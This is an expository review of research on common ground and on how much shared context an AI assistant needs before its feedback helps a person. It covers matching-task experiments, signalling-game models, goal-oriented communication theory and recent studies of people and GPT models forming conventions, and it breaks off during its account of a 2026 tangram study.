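# How much shared context an AI assistant needs before its feedback helps a person

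## What shared context is and what feedback takes for granted

Shared context is what two partners in a conversation both know, believe and assume, and what each thinks the other knows, believes and assumes. People rely on it whenever they talk, because nobody spells out everything a sentence depends on. It matters for AI assistants because much of what they produce is feedback. Feedback here means anything an assistant tells a person in response to what the person said, did or made, including confirmations, advice and corrections.

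Feedback can be correct in general and still mislead a particular person. Suppose a woman repainting a door tells an assistant that her paint has gone thick and asks what to do. The assistant tells her to stir in water a spoonful at a time. This is sound advice for water-based paint, but hers is an oil-based enamel, which water does not thin, and a few spoonfuls ruin it. The advice looks right to her because it answers her question. She knows what kind of paint she has but doesn't think to mention it, and the assistant assumes it is the more common kind.

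### Common ground and how people build it

The usual vocabulary for this comes from psychologists who study conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". "Mutual" is the demanding part. Two people can each know a fact without its being common ground, because neither knows that the other knows it. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, give an exact condition, and it refers to itself. Call the condition i. One partner can treat a proposition p as common ground when that partner has good reason to think i holds:

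i = both partners have information that p, and both also have information that i.

The loop is deliberate because it spares the partners an endless series (A knows that B knows that A knows...) that nobody could work through in the middle of a sentence. "Having information" is a loose term that covers seeing, hearing and merely assuming. In the paint case, p is "the tin holds oil-based enamel". The woman wrote as though p were common ground, but only she had that information.

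Clark and Bangerter divide common ground by its source. Communal common ground comes from the knowledge that members of a community share. Two strangers who discover that they both work at the University of Illinois, for example, can immediately talk about "the stadium". Personal common ground comes from what two people have already discussed or can both perceive, such as a cup of coffee on the table between them. The division is useful for AI systems, though it applies only roughly. A chatbot trained on a great deal of published text has plenty of communal knowledge to draw on, but it starts with very little personal common ground unless it keeps notes from earlier conversations or the person gives it files.

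People constantly leave things unsaid and rely on common ground to fill them in. In an experiment that Clark and Bangerter recount, a student stopped people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph of four types of flowers and asked how they would describe the colour of "this flower". His words alone didn't identify which flower he meant. When one flower stood out slightly, 55 per cent described it straight away and the others asked which one he meant. When none stood out, only 15 per cent described a flower and the rest asked. So most people noticed when the context didn't identify the flower, though a few guessed anyway.

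Common ground also needs upkeep as a conversation moves. Grounding is the exchange by which partners give each other evidence that something has got across. Clark and Brennan illustrate it with a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account Alan had uttered a question at the start but had not yet succeeded in asking it. Every contribution has a presentation phase, in which one partner offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. Before that evidence arrives Barbara could be in any of four states:

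- she did not notice that Alan spoke
- she noticed but did not hear him correctly
- she heard him correctly but did not understand what he meant
- she understood

The evidence that a listener has understood can be slight, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention. Often it is a reply that fits what was said, and a reply that doesn't fit reveals a misunderstanding. When Groucho Marx says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where he should meet him, the audience knows at once that Chico has misunderstood "meet." A reply that fits is weaker evidence. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, point out that a listener who carries on may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand. The advice about water, for example, fits the question but concerns the wrong paint.

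How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan call the required level the grounding criterion. Partners aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives an example in which Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood their arrangement if Don will be at the restaurant bar anyway and Michael's arrival time hardly matters. Callers to British directory enquiries, who had to get every digit right, repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time. Partners can also differ on how much evidence is enough. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

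If the criterion for enough shared context depends on the purpose, then any minimum applies only to a particular purpose, and looking for a single figure is probably a mistake.

The principle of least collaborative effort is that partners in a conversation try to minimise the work they do together, from the moment one starts a contribution to the moment both accept it. Clark and Brennan use it to replace an older view, which they trace partly to the philosopher Paul Grice, that a speaker should find the briefest wording the listener will fully understand. Saying something rough and letting the other person fix it often takes less effort than planning a perfect sentence.

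The effort it takes to communicate depends on the medium. Someone talking face to face can say "okay" at exactly the right moment. When people type, that timing is hard and the "okay" may interrupt, so acknowledgements take more effort. Switching turns does too, so people put more into each turn. Clark and Brennan were writing about people who type to other people, but a chat window with an assistant has much the same limits. The woman's one-line message was an ordinary rough presentation, which a friend standing next to her would have completed by glancing at the label.

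### The matching task

Most of the evidence about how partners build common ground comes from one kind of experiment, the matching task, in which a director describes items and a matcher picks them out. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer devised it in the 1960s, and researchers now run versions of it with AI systems as partners. In the version by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, two students sat with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, black silhouettes that are made from seven simple shapes and look vaguely like people. The director's cards were in a target order, and the matcher's were in a random one. The two could talk as much as they liked until the matcher had her cards in the director's order. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair repeated the task, for six rounds in total.

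On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth and last trial, it was "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, directors went from an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial to 8 on the last, and from 3.7 turns to about one. The share of placements in which the director just named the figure and the matcher said okay rose from 18 to 84 per cent, and the share in which the matcher asked for more description fell from 36 to 3 per cent.

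Some of this may be because each card placed during a trial leaves fewer candidates, so the director has less to rule out. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position within the first trial but by only 0.4 within the sixth, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. By then the pairs had conventions, which are ways of referring to something that partners settle on and reuse, and a convention works about as well with twelve cards on the table as with two.

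The sample was only eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates, but other studies have found the same shortening. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), one pair went from 54 words on a figure to 11 by the third trial and 4 by the sixth, and the paper lists several other studies with the same pattern.

A listener's responses help directors shorten their descriptions in a way that practice alone does not explain. In 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer had some speakers describe figures to a live partner who could say "uh-huh" or "which one?", while others described the same sort of figures into a tape recorder for a future listener. Both groups had the same amount of practice. By Clark and Bangerter's account, descriptions fell from ten words to two when the partner could respond and did not shorten at all when nobody could. Short descriptions are not necessarily good ones, but Clark and Bangerter add that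 later studies found descriptions made without a responding listener were also worse in quality, and some were impossible to grasp.

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark studied listeners in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). They kept the director and the matcher and added an overhearer, who heard the whole conversation and tried to arrange the same figures but could not speak. The overhearers listened to a recording in one experiment and sat in the same room in another. In both, they did worse than the matchers, though both groups heard the same words. This is probably because a director stops explaining once the matcher has understood, which may be well before the overhearer has, and the overhearer cannot ask for more.

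An AI assistant that reads a complete transcript of a team's discussion is in the overhearer's position, so it may understand less than the participants did even though it has every word. But *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes work by Jean Fox Tree in which people who overheard a dialogue understood more than people who overheard a monologue. A follow-up attributed the gain to hearing more than one way of seeing each shape. So part of the benefit of conversation is better information, which an overhearer can also get.

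It is open to dispute how much of the rest depends on common ground in the strict, mutual sense. *Unconfounding Common Ground* proposes that an experiment should hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common. Neither of the experiments above quite does this, because a speaker talking to a tape recorder lacks any information about what the listener has grasped, and an overhearer gets answers to somebody else's doubts. In *Anchoring Comprehension in Linguistic Precedents* (2002), Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar had listeners settle on names for objects with one speaker and then brought in a new speaker who used the same names. If listeners kept track of who shared which name, the newcomer should have slowed them down, but their eye movements showed no delay.

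That is decent evidence that a listener can often manage with the information alone, without working out who else has it. This seems less likely to be true of the speaker, who has to decide what to leave out. The woman with the paint left out the one fact that mattered because of what she assumed the assistant would know.

### What feedback presupposes

Even a plain reference takes a lot for granted. A speaker who says "the dog that just barked", on Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs' analysis, presupposes that the listener is paying attention and knows the language, that she can see the animal as fitting the description, and that the description together with their common ground picks out one dog. Feedback on what somebody is doing needs that and more:

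- The same referents. "The paint" has to mean the same tin to both.
- The same goal and constraints. Thinning helps someone who wants a smooth coat from a brush. It is no use to someone who hoped to fill a crack, and someone painting a nursery may have ruled out solvents.
- The same view of the current state. If she already thinned the paint this morning and it has thickened again, something else is wrong, and advice that was right at nine o'clock is wrong by noon.
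- Some way for the person to check the result. She could have tried the water on a spoonful of paint in a jar lid.

The check limits the harm when the person and the assistant misunderstand each other, but unlike the others, it doesn't help them agree about tins or goals. With a check on the jar lid, she would have lost a spoonful of enamel and learned that the assistant had the wrong paint in mind.

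The matching task supplies nearly all of this in advance. The experimenters told the students that their figures were identical, gave both the same goal and, after each trial, told them which positions did not match. The pairs had to agree between themselves on which figure each description referred to. They made errors on only 2 per cent of placements, but that is weak evidence about partners who want different things or who never find out that they were wrong.

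### Three readings of a minimum

The claim that an assistant needs a minimum of shared context before its feedback helps can mean at least three things, which predict different results. In what follows, s is how much context the person and the assistant share, and V(s) is the value of the feedback to the person compared with no feedback.

1. Below some level s*, feedback does nothing. V(s) is zero until s reaches s* and positive after that. Speaking too early wastes the person's time and little else.
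2. Below s*, feedback harms. V(s) is negative there, and the person would have done better with silence. The ruined enamel is a case of this. With the jar-lid test it would have been close to a case of feedback doing nothing, so the same shortfall in overlap can fit either description depending on whether the person can check.
3. Feedback is worth most at middling overlap and little at both ends. With almost nothing shared, the assistant's words do not connect with the person's problem. With everything shared, it has nothing to add. The students in the matching task had the same figures but only one of them knew the order, and that gap was their whole reason for talking. Confirmation may be a partial exception, since it can be worth something to hear that someone else reached the same answer from the same facts.

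An experiment needs a group that receives no feedback to distinguish useless feedback from harmful feedback, because people given either will do worse than people given good feedback. It also needs to test at least three levels of overlap to find a peak in the middle, which a study that compares only "low" with "high" will miss. Treating s as one number is also a simplification, because the woman and her assistant agreed completely about the goal but were talking about different paint.

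## Whether there is a minimum: evidence from people and machines that start with no shared language

People who speak the same language already have so much common ground that researchers can learn little from their conversations about how little communication requires. So researchers put people or computer programs in situations where no signal means anything yet, and see whether communication emerges and what feedback it takes.

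### The signalling game

Most of this work builds on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each state has one matching action, and if the receiver picks it, both players earn a reward.

Suppose the woman with the thickened paint walks into a shop abroad where nobody speaks her language. She knows whether her paint is oil-based or water-based, and she can hold up a red card or a blue one. The shopkeeper can hand her white spirit or point her to the tap. Red can mean oil and blue water, or the reverse, and either arrangement always works if both of them follow it. Lewis called these arrangements signalling systems. Neither is better, so she and the shopkeeper need a convention.

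Other arrangements are bad but stable. If she holds up the red card no matter which paint is in the tin, the shopkeeper does best to ignore it and point to the tap, because most paint is water-based. While he ignores the cards, she gains nothing by using them differently. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, and her exchange with the AI assistant came close to one. She would have said "My paint has gone thick" about either kind of paint, so the assistant assumed it was the more common kind.

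With only two states, signals and actions, players can escape pooling by simple reinforcement, in which each reward strengthens the link between signal and meaning that earned it. With more of them, that guarantee disappears, and players can settle on a mixture of informative and uninformative signals. Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, rebuilt four existing models in one common framework to find out what gets learners past these traps every time. They conclude that a learned signalling system needs:

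- some information about what the signals refer to
- a bias against ambiguity, meaning against one signal for several meanings
- some loss of information, such as forgetting

Forgetting is on the list because it lets early accidental associations fade, which leaves room for better ones. Without it, a pair that happened to use red for both kinds of paint in its first few rounds would keep that record forever.

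Mutual knowledge is not on the list, although Lewis gave it a central role. In simulations by Dale Barr that Spike and colleagues describe, populations were more likely to arrive at one shared system when agents used only what they had learned from their own interactions. One kind of population did so more efficiently with a very short memory. So mutual knowledge probably isn't part of the minimum, at least for agents this simple.

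### The redundancy paradox

The information about what signals refer to has to come from somewhere. In Lewis's game the environment supplies it through the reward. In other models the players supply it themselves, usually by pointing, and Spike and colleagues separate three kinds:

- yes/no feedback, where the sender indicates whether the receiver picked the right meaning
- referential feedback, where the sender indicates what she meant
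- interpretation feedback, where the receiver indicates what he took her to mean

Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, object that such explanations assume what they set out to explain. A player who can indicate the meaning she intended can already communicate it, so the new signal only duplicates what pointing does (the signal redundancy paradox). If the woman can point at the bottle of white spirit, she doesn't need a red card. They extend the objection to animal alarm calls, arguing that a predator's attack is at least as forceful a sign as pointing that a monkey has misread the call.

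The paradox is strongest as a puzzle about how language began. It is weaker for partners who can already point a little, because once they have settled a card's meaning by pointing at a bottle, they can use the card when the bottle is out of sight. But a version of the paradox applies to any AI assistant, which can't reliably tell someone "that's wrong" without already knowing what the person was trying to do.

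### How far right-or-wrong feedback can go

Blythe and Fisch built a model that gives an exact limit. It simulates a large population of agents with S signals for expressing M meanings. In each interaction, a signaller picks a topic and chooses a signal by sampling from its memories of which signals went with that topic. The receiver interprets the signal by combining how likely each topic seemed beforehand with its own record of what the signal tends to mean. With feedback, the receiver then learns whether its interpretation matched the topic. A match adds a memory linking the signal to the meaning, and a mismatch only weakens older memories. At the start, every signal is equally likely for every meaning.

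Two more quantities matter. The rate of information loss is λ: each update multiplies the strength of older memories by 1 − λ. The other, α, is the strength of a built-in memory that every agent has for every signal and never forgets. It sets how much variety agents expect in the signals for one meaning. The product λα is the pressure towards using all the signals indiscriminately. Communication emerges from this start only if

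M < 1/(λα).

Suppose one signal becomes slightly more common for one meaning by chance. Feedback amplifies this difference only when receivers guess right, which at first happens about once in M attempts, so the amplification is proportional to 1/M. Forgetting erodes the difference at a rate proportional to λα. The difference therefore grows only if 1/M is larger than λα. In one set of Blythe and Fisch's simulations, λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, so λα is 0.0005 and the limit is 2,000 meanings.

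An existing convention can survive beyond the limit. Under the same equations, a stable communicative state exists as long as M is below S²/(4(S − 1)λα), which is about 6,500 meanings with 12 signals. Between 2,000 and 6,500 meanings, feedback can therefore maintain a system that it couldn't reliably start.

This is among the models' clearest examples of feedback that has no effect until some condition holds. But that condition concerns how many things a signal might mean and doesn't measure how much two agents share.

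### Starting without feedback

Blythe and Fisch also removed the feedback altogether. The receiver then simply assumes that its interpretation was right and stores it. Communication can still emerge, and with any number of meanings, provided that

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V)).

The new symbols all have a maximum of 1:

- C, for certainty, is how much the likely topics change from one interaction to the next. At 0 the situation never gives any clue to the topic, and at 1 it leaves exactly one possibility.
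- A, for alignment, is how closely the signaller's and the receiver's expectations about the topic match before anyone signals. At 1 they are identical, and at 0 they are unrelated.
- V is how much agents differ from one another in the signals they use for a meaning. At 0 they all behave alike. (It has nothing to do with V(s), the value of feedback.)

If λα stays at 0.0005, C is 0.05 and V is 0.2, then (1 − V)/(1 + V) is 0.667 and C(1 − V) is 0.04. A therefore has to exceed 0.667 + 0.0005/0.04, or about 0.68.

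This alignment threshold applies to the case without feedback, so it doesn't show how much context an assistant must share before its feedback works. Nor does 0.68 mean that 68 per cent of the context is shared. With C so low, even perfectly aligned agents have only a faint idea of the topic. If there are 36 meanings and A is 0.68, two agents who each guessed the topic in advance would agree about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by chance. The threshold also varies widely with V, from about 0.92 when V is 0.05 to about 0.35 when V is 0.5, and if all agents behave identically, no amount of alignment is enough. In the model, V follows from the other parameters, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

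Differences between agents help because the agents move towards each other at slightly different rates. Suppose one agent uses a signal for a meaning 80 per cent of the time and another uses it 60 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the model, the second agent's use rises at a rate of 0.024 while the first's falls at 0.016. Their average use therefore goes up, and the majority signal becomes more common. Two agents who both start at 70 per cent, the same average, do not change.

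Comparing the two cases suggests that feedback can do harm. With 10,000 meanings and well-aligned agents, the model predicts that a population without feedback will start to communicate and that a population with right-or-wrong feedback will not. Blythe and Fisch write that feedback can be "counterproductive" at this stage. This fits the view that feedback below the minimum is worse than none, but the harm comes from a rigid learning rule, under which agents with feedback add nothing to memory after a failed interaction. At first, nearly all interactions fail. A cleverer learner could ignore the feedback and do as well as the population without it. Blythe and Fisch also say they are not denying that feedback has a role in everyday conversation.

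### What the feedback has to contain

People can make use of more than a verdict. In Sulik and Lupyan's *Success in Signaling*, pairs played a game in which a signaller gave a one-word clue and the other player guessed the target word. For "bride", "groom" is a good clue and "wedding" a poorer one. The players could use any English word, but knowing English helped only partly, because the signaller had to use "groom" to mean "bride". The experimenters used published data on word associations to choose some targets on which the two players' perspectives matched and others on which they did not. Roughly, a mismatch means that the clue that comes to mind for someone who knows the target doesn't lead the guesser back to it.

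Each pair played under one of four feedback conditions:

| Condition | What the signaller learned | What the guesser learned | Improvement where perspectives differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | the guess | the target | yes |
| Minimal | right or wrong | right or wrong | no |
| Signaller only | the guess | nothing | yes |
| Receiver only | nothing | the target | no |

Pairs whose perspectives matched improved over the game whatever feedback they got, but pairs whose perspectives differed improved only if the signaller heard what their partner had guessed. They did not improve when the signaller heard only whether the guess was right. Each pair saw each target only once, so they improved by learning to choose clues that work for someone else.

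The likely reason is that a verdict doesn't show what went wrong. A signaller who hears only that "wedding" failed doesn't know how her partner interpreted her signal, but she can tell if she sees that he guessed "cake".

A person who asks an assistant for help is the signaller. The useful reply is the assistant's own interpretation, which takes very little shared context to state. "I'm assuming this is water-based paint" would have saved the enamel, and the assistant could have written it without knowing what was in the tin. A verdict such as "you're thinning it wrongly" helps only if the assistant has the right paint in mind. So the minimum probably differs between kinds of feedback as well as between purposes.

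The experiment is weaker evidence about what the minimum looks like. Every pair got feedback of some kind, so we can't tell from the flat scores whether the feedback was useless or harmful. Average performance was also similar in all four conditions, and the short conference paper doesn't report the number of pairs or any effect sizes. But the result for matched perspectives fits the idea that feedback adds little when partners already see things the same way.

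Nikolaus (2024), in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, tested more noise levels. Two neural networks played a signalling game in which the sender described one of 256 possible objects with ten binary symbols and the receiver had to pick it out from two candidates. Noise blanked out each symbol with a fixed probability. In one version, the receiver could send back a binary symbol after each one it received. Without noise, both versions were almost perfect and feedback added nothing. With noise, the version with feedback always did better, and its advantage grew until noise reached 70 per cent. At 90 per cent, the advantage shrank and results varied more between runs, though there were only three runs at each setting.

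At 90 per cent noise, one symbol in ten survives on average, and in about 35 per cent of games none does, so the receiver has almost nothing to respond to. Of these experiments, this one best supports the view that feedback helps most at intermediate levels of shared context. The feedback channel never did harm. However, noise is an imperfect stand-in for missing context, because the receiver can see that a symbol is blank, whereas nothing in the message about the paint showed the assistant that a fact was missing.

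The symbols that Nikolaus's networks sent back had almost no correlation with whether the last symbol received was blank, so they did not work as requests to repeat. Early in a message they tended to echo the symbol that had just arrived. They also carried information about the two candidates, and the sender could see only the target. When Nikolaus trained receivers to report only that something was missing, they did better than receivers that could send nothing back, but worse than those that developed their own code. As in the word game, sending back more than a signal of failure helped.

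The feedback channel still helped when objects had ten attributes with 1,000 possible values each, which allows vastly more than 2,000 meanings. Nikolaus's model differs too much from Blythe and Fisch's for a strict comparison with their limit, but it probably matters that Nikolaus's receiver chose between two candidates, so a blind guess was right half the time instead of once in M. Whether feedback helps may depend less on how many meanings exist than on how many are plausible at that moment. A shared situation can cut that number sharply, as in the matching task, where the students had twelve cards in front of them.

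### Building on a first convention

People who start with no signals often fail, even with plenty of feedback. *Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025) reports on 23 pairs in Leiden who played a game from Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie's *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*. Each player moves a marker around a grid of four coloured squares. Both can see both markers move, but each sees only the colours on their own grid. The pair scores if both finish on the same colour, and they try to score as many times in a row as possible. They have no other way to communicate, so they have to use their movements as signals, and each has to notice that the other's movements are meant as signals.

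Eleven of the 23 pairs developed a reliable system, compared with 11 of 20 in the earlier *Need for Structure and the Emergence of Communication* (Kouwenhoven, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2022) and 7 of 12 in the original study.

The successful pairs typically began with a default colour, such as red, that both players went to whenever they could. Eventually one player had no red square and moved back and forth instead, and the other took this to mean "not red". The pair could then add more signals. One pair ended up with anticlockwise circles for green, clockwise circles for yellow and side-to-side movement for blue. In the 2022 report, 12 pairs found a default colour, and all but one got beyond it. In the pairs that failed, at least one player typically stuck to a private system and ignored what the other was doing.

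Players saw all the colours after each round, and pairs in the 2022 report played about 255 rounds on average, so the failures did not come from a lack of feedback. The feedback showed how the round had ended but not what anyone had meant by moving in a circle. This supports the view that feedback does little until a minimum of shared context is in place. That minimum was only a single colour, though, which players could settle on just by noticing which rounds had gone well. No group played without feedback, and pairs that found a default colour may have been more attentive than the rest.

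Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the players a questionnaire on how much they need structure in their lives, and pairs whose answers differed more scored higher. The difference accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores among 20 pairs. This result could easily be due to chance, but it conflicts with any simple rule that more overlap is better.

Kouwenhoven also had 15 people build an artificial vocabulary with a language model, Llama 3 70B. They settled on shared words and used them reliably. This is weaker evidence about starting from zero, because a model trained on human text already has much in common with people.

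### Succeeding with opposite meanings

All these experiments take success at the task as evidence that partners mean the same things. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that partners can succeed while meaning different things. In their game, two simulated agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees red or green, and the receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Both learn whether they earned the reward. The sender never sees the switch, the receiver never sees the colour, and neither knows in advance which action goes with which colour.

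After 10,000 rounds the pairs were earning the maximum reward. In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs both agents used the signals in the same way, and in another 40 per cent they used them in exactly opposite ways. Suppose the right response to red is to open the switch. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B has learned to open the switch when it receives "ba". But B sends "du" for red, and A has learned to open the switch when it receives "du". Each signal means one thing from A to B and the opposite from B to A, yet every round succeeds, so nothing in the pair's own exchanges will expose the false agreement.

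When there are only two agents, opposite meanings are arguably not a misunderstanding, since two people can get along perfectly well if each speaks their own language and understands the other's. But after a third agent joined and another 10,000 rounds were played, the groups averaged only 80 per cent of the maximum reward, and the runs that had ended with opposite meanings accounted for the shortfall.

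When three agents all interacted with one another from the beginning, the problem almost disappeared, and senders' signals had the intended effect 98 per cent of the time. This is because B has to read signals from both A and C, so A and C must send in the same code. A also has to read C's signals, so A must read the same code it sends. Two agents don't face this constraint, and three agents don't either if two of them never interact. Kondylidis and colleagues tested that three-agent arrangement and found the same failure as with pairs.

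For a fixed pair with a fixed task, then, the feedback was as useful as possible even though the partners' interpretations were exactly opposed. This counts against any strict minimum of shared meaning. It should give users little reassurance, though, because months of good results don't prove that a person and an assistant mean the same thing by "finished" or "urgent". The difference may become apparent only when a colleague takes over the conversation.

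### Sensing progress instead of sharing a language

Some theorists define successful communication as achieving a goal, because partners may never find out whether they mean the same things. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine that Bob receives a radio message from Alice, an extraterrestrial. If Alice had "left" and "right" swapped, along with every related pair of words, the two could still have a conversation that made sense to both. Juba and Sudan therefore judge the conversation by whether Bob can get what he wants from it.

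Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the idea to goals in general. A user wants to achieve something and needs help from a server whose language the user doesn't know. Their everyday example is a computer that has to print a page on a printer without knowing what format it accepts. The theory needs two main ingredients:

- The server is helpful, which means that some user, though perhaps not this one, could achieve the goal with it.
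- The user has sensing, a test that reports whether the exchange is making progress. The test has to be safe, so that it eventually gives a negative result if there is no progress. It also has to be viable, so that with the right way of communicating it keeps giving positive results.

With both, the user can always succeed without any shared language, by trying the possible ways of communicating one by one and dropping each one that fails the test. In the printer example, the computer sends the page in one format after another and checks what comes out.

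This is a serious objection to the idea of a minimum. Even when partners start with almost nothing in common, their feedback becomes useful as long as one of them can tell whether things are going well. This also avoids part of the redundancy paradox, because people can see from a printed page whether the format was right without anyone explaining what they meant.

Bob's success depends heavily on whether he can check Alice's answers. Juba and Sudan prove that he can get answers to hard computational questions from a powerful and helpful Alice if the questions belong to a class called PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This works because there are methods for checking Alice's answers even if Bob could never have found them himself. Outside that class, for any strategy Bob adopts, there is some Alice who would help somebody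 else but misleads him. This is a mathematical version of harmful feedback, and it arises where Bob cannot check the answers. Goldreich and colleagues likewise prove that sensing is necessary when the user has one limited exchange in which to succeed, but not strictly necessary when the goal goes on indefinitely and tolerates some early failures.

The method can also be extremely slow. The further down the list the right way of communicating is, the more wrong attempts the user makes first, and the list grows exponentially with the length of the description each candidate needs. A description of 20 binary digits already allows about a million candidates. Goldreich and colleagues prove that in general no method does much better. They recommend trying the likeliest candidates first, but a user with a good idea of what is likely already has something very like common ground. Juba and Sudan (2010),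 in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, acknowledge that inefficiency has been a principal criticism of the theory, and their remedy is to assume that user and server start with compatible beliefs. Shared context thus makes communication fast enough to be worthwhile, although Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues (2018), in *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty*, show that agreeing on the context first can itself take a great deal of communication.

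Wrong attempts also have to do little lasting harm. Goldreich and colleagues show that it helps if the user can reset the server after a failure or try things out on small cases that don't matter. A page of gibberish from a printer wastes only a sheet of paper. If the woman had had a few jar lids of enamel to experiment on, she could have found the right thinner despite any amount of misunderstanding, but her only tin allowed a single attempt.

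## Measuring what people and current AI systems come to share

Researchers can't observe common ground directly, so they infer it from what partners say and do. In matching tasks they mostly rely on four measures:

- accuracy, the share of items the matcher identifies correctly
- words, how many the pair uses in a round or for each item
- turns, how often the conversation passes from one partner to the other
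- reuse, how much of the wording for an item carries over to the next time it comes up

As in the older tangram experiments, people who build common ground need fewer words and turns without losing accuracy, and they reuse some of their earlier wording. Each of these signs can also appear for other reasons. For example, if the woman with the enamel and her assistant had both kept writing "paint", they would have scored well on reuse while meaning different paints.

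### What the measures miss

The score for word reuse depends on the formula. Suppose a director calls a basket "tall round basket, dark handle" in one round and "dark handle" in the next. One method divides the number of repeated words by the number of words in the new description, which gives 2/2, or 1. Another, the Jaccard index, divides it by the number of different words in the two descriptions combined, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. Shortening a description this way therefore lowers the score only under the second method. A pair that repeats the same long description every time gets 1 on both.

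Accuracy can also mislead as a measure of shared context. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had vision-language models play a game in which two players each have three photographs and must work out which ones they share. Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human score of 16.6. But the models tended to reveal their answers during the conversation and copy each other. Copying raises the score when both players happen to have the same correct answers, as they did in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more, out of six, in those rounds than in the others, while for people the difference was less than a tenth of a point. A revised prompt that told the model not to reveal its guesses cut the difference to about a quarter of a point.

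Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether reused wording is evidence that partners are drawing on their history together. They took two pairs who had each described the same tangram at about the same stage of the game, and combined one player's side of the first conversation with the other player's side of the second. If partners share wording because of their history, these spliced pairs should share less of it. Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in spliced ones, but among pairs of GPT-5 agents, about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording whether the pair was real or spliced.

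This is good evidence that reused wording doesn't prove common ground, but weaker evidence that the agents had none. Their turns were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of one shape will almost always have a phrase in common, so the real pairs had no room to score higher. When Wang and colleagues counted how much wording the agents reused instead of whether they reused any, real pairs scored modestly higher in the middle rounds. The agents also had less chance to develop shorthand. The software ended a session as soon as an agent gave away a target's label, so agents described each tangram 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

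### People and GPT-5.2 matching baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (July 2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues repeated the classic matching task with people and GPT-5.2 in every combination of roles. The items were 12 baskets, which, like tangrams, have no ready-made names to tell them apart. The matcher also had a few extra baskets to rule out. The 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time. They kept their roles throughout and could type as much as they liked.

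| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (no clear trend) |

Human pairs finished above 90 per cent. Pairs with an AI director and a human matcher started slightly better than human pairs, but at that rate of decline they would have fallen to about 40 per cent by the fourth round.

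Human pairs also used about 75 fewer words in each successive round. AI pairs began with roughly three times as many words as human pairs and never cut back. Pairs in which a person directed and the AI matched worked hardest, partly because the AI kept asking for confirmation it didn't need. In one such conversation, which Zeng and colleagues print in an appendix, the director described a basket as a front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and the AI asked whether it had little feet. The director adopted this detail and by the last round was calling it "the front facing rabbit with feet", which the AI confirmed as the rabbit with red eyes and little feet.

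Some human pairs showed common ground that counting repeated words would miss. One pair described a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". This phrase may share no words with their earlier description, and someone who wasn't there wouldn't know which basket it meant.

The steep fall in accuracy with AI directors is hard to interpret because some of it had little to do with shared meaning. After the first round, the AI sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. One human matcher spent two rounds working out with the AI which of two similar baskets it was describing, and chose correctly both times. In the third round, the AI described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. In the fourth, it described one the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher pointed this out, the AI replied that this was correct. A human director who kept losing their place on the list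 would also lower accuracy, even if the director and matcher understood each other's words well.

The AI kept the full text of earlier rounds but not the pictures that went with it. It could read that a description had worked in round one, but it couldn't see which basket the description referred to.

### Tangrams with the answer after every round

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (February 2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues gave both partners much more information about their mistakes. Pairs played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, so each figure came up five times, and the partners swapped roles every round. The director sent one description and the matcher picked a figure, without any discussion. Both then saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had chosen. The AI was GPT-5.

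Human pairs improved from 81 per cent accuracy in the first ten rounds to 93 per cent in the last ten. AI pairs started at 56 per cent and reached 86 per cent in the second ten rounds and 99 per cent by the fourth ten. Mixed pairs started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70 per cent.

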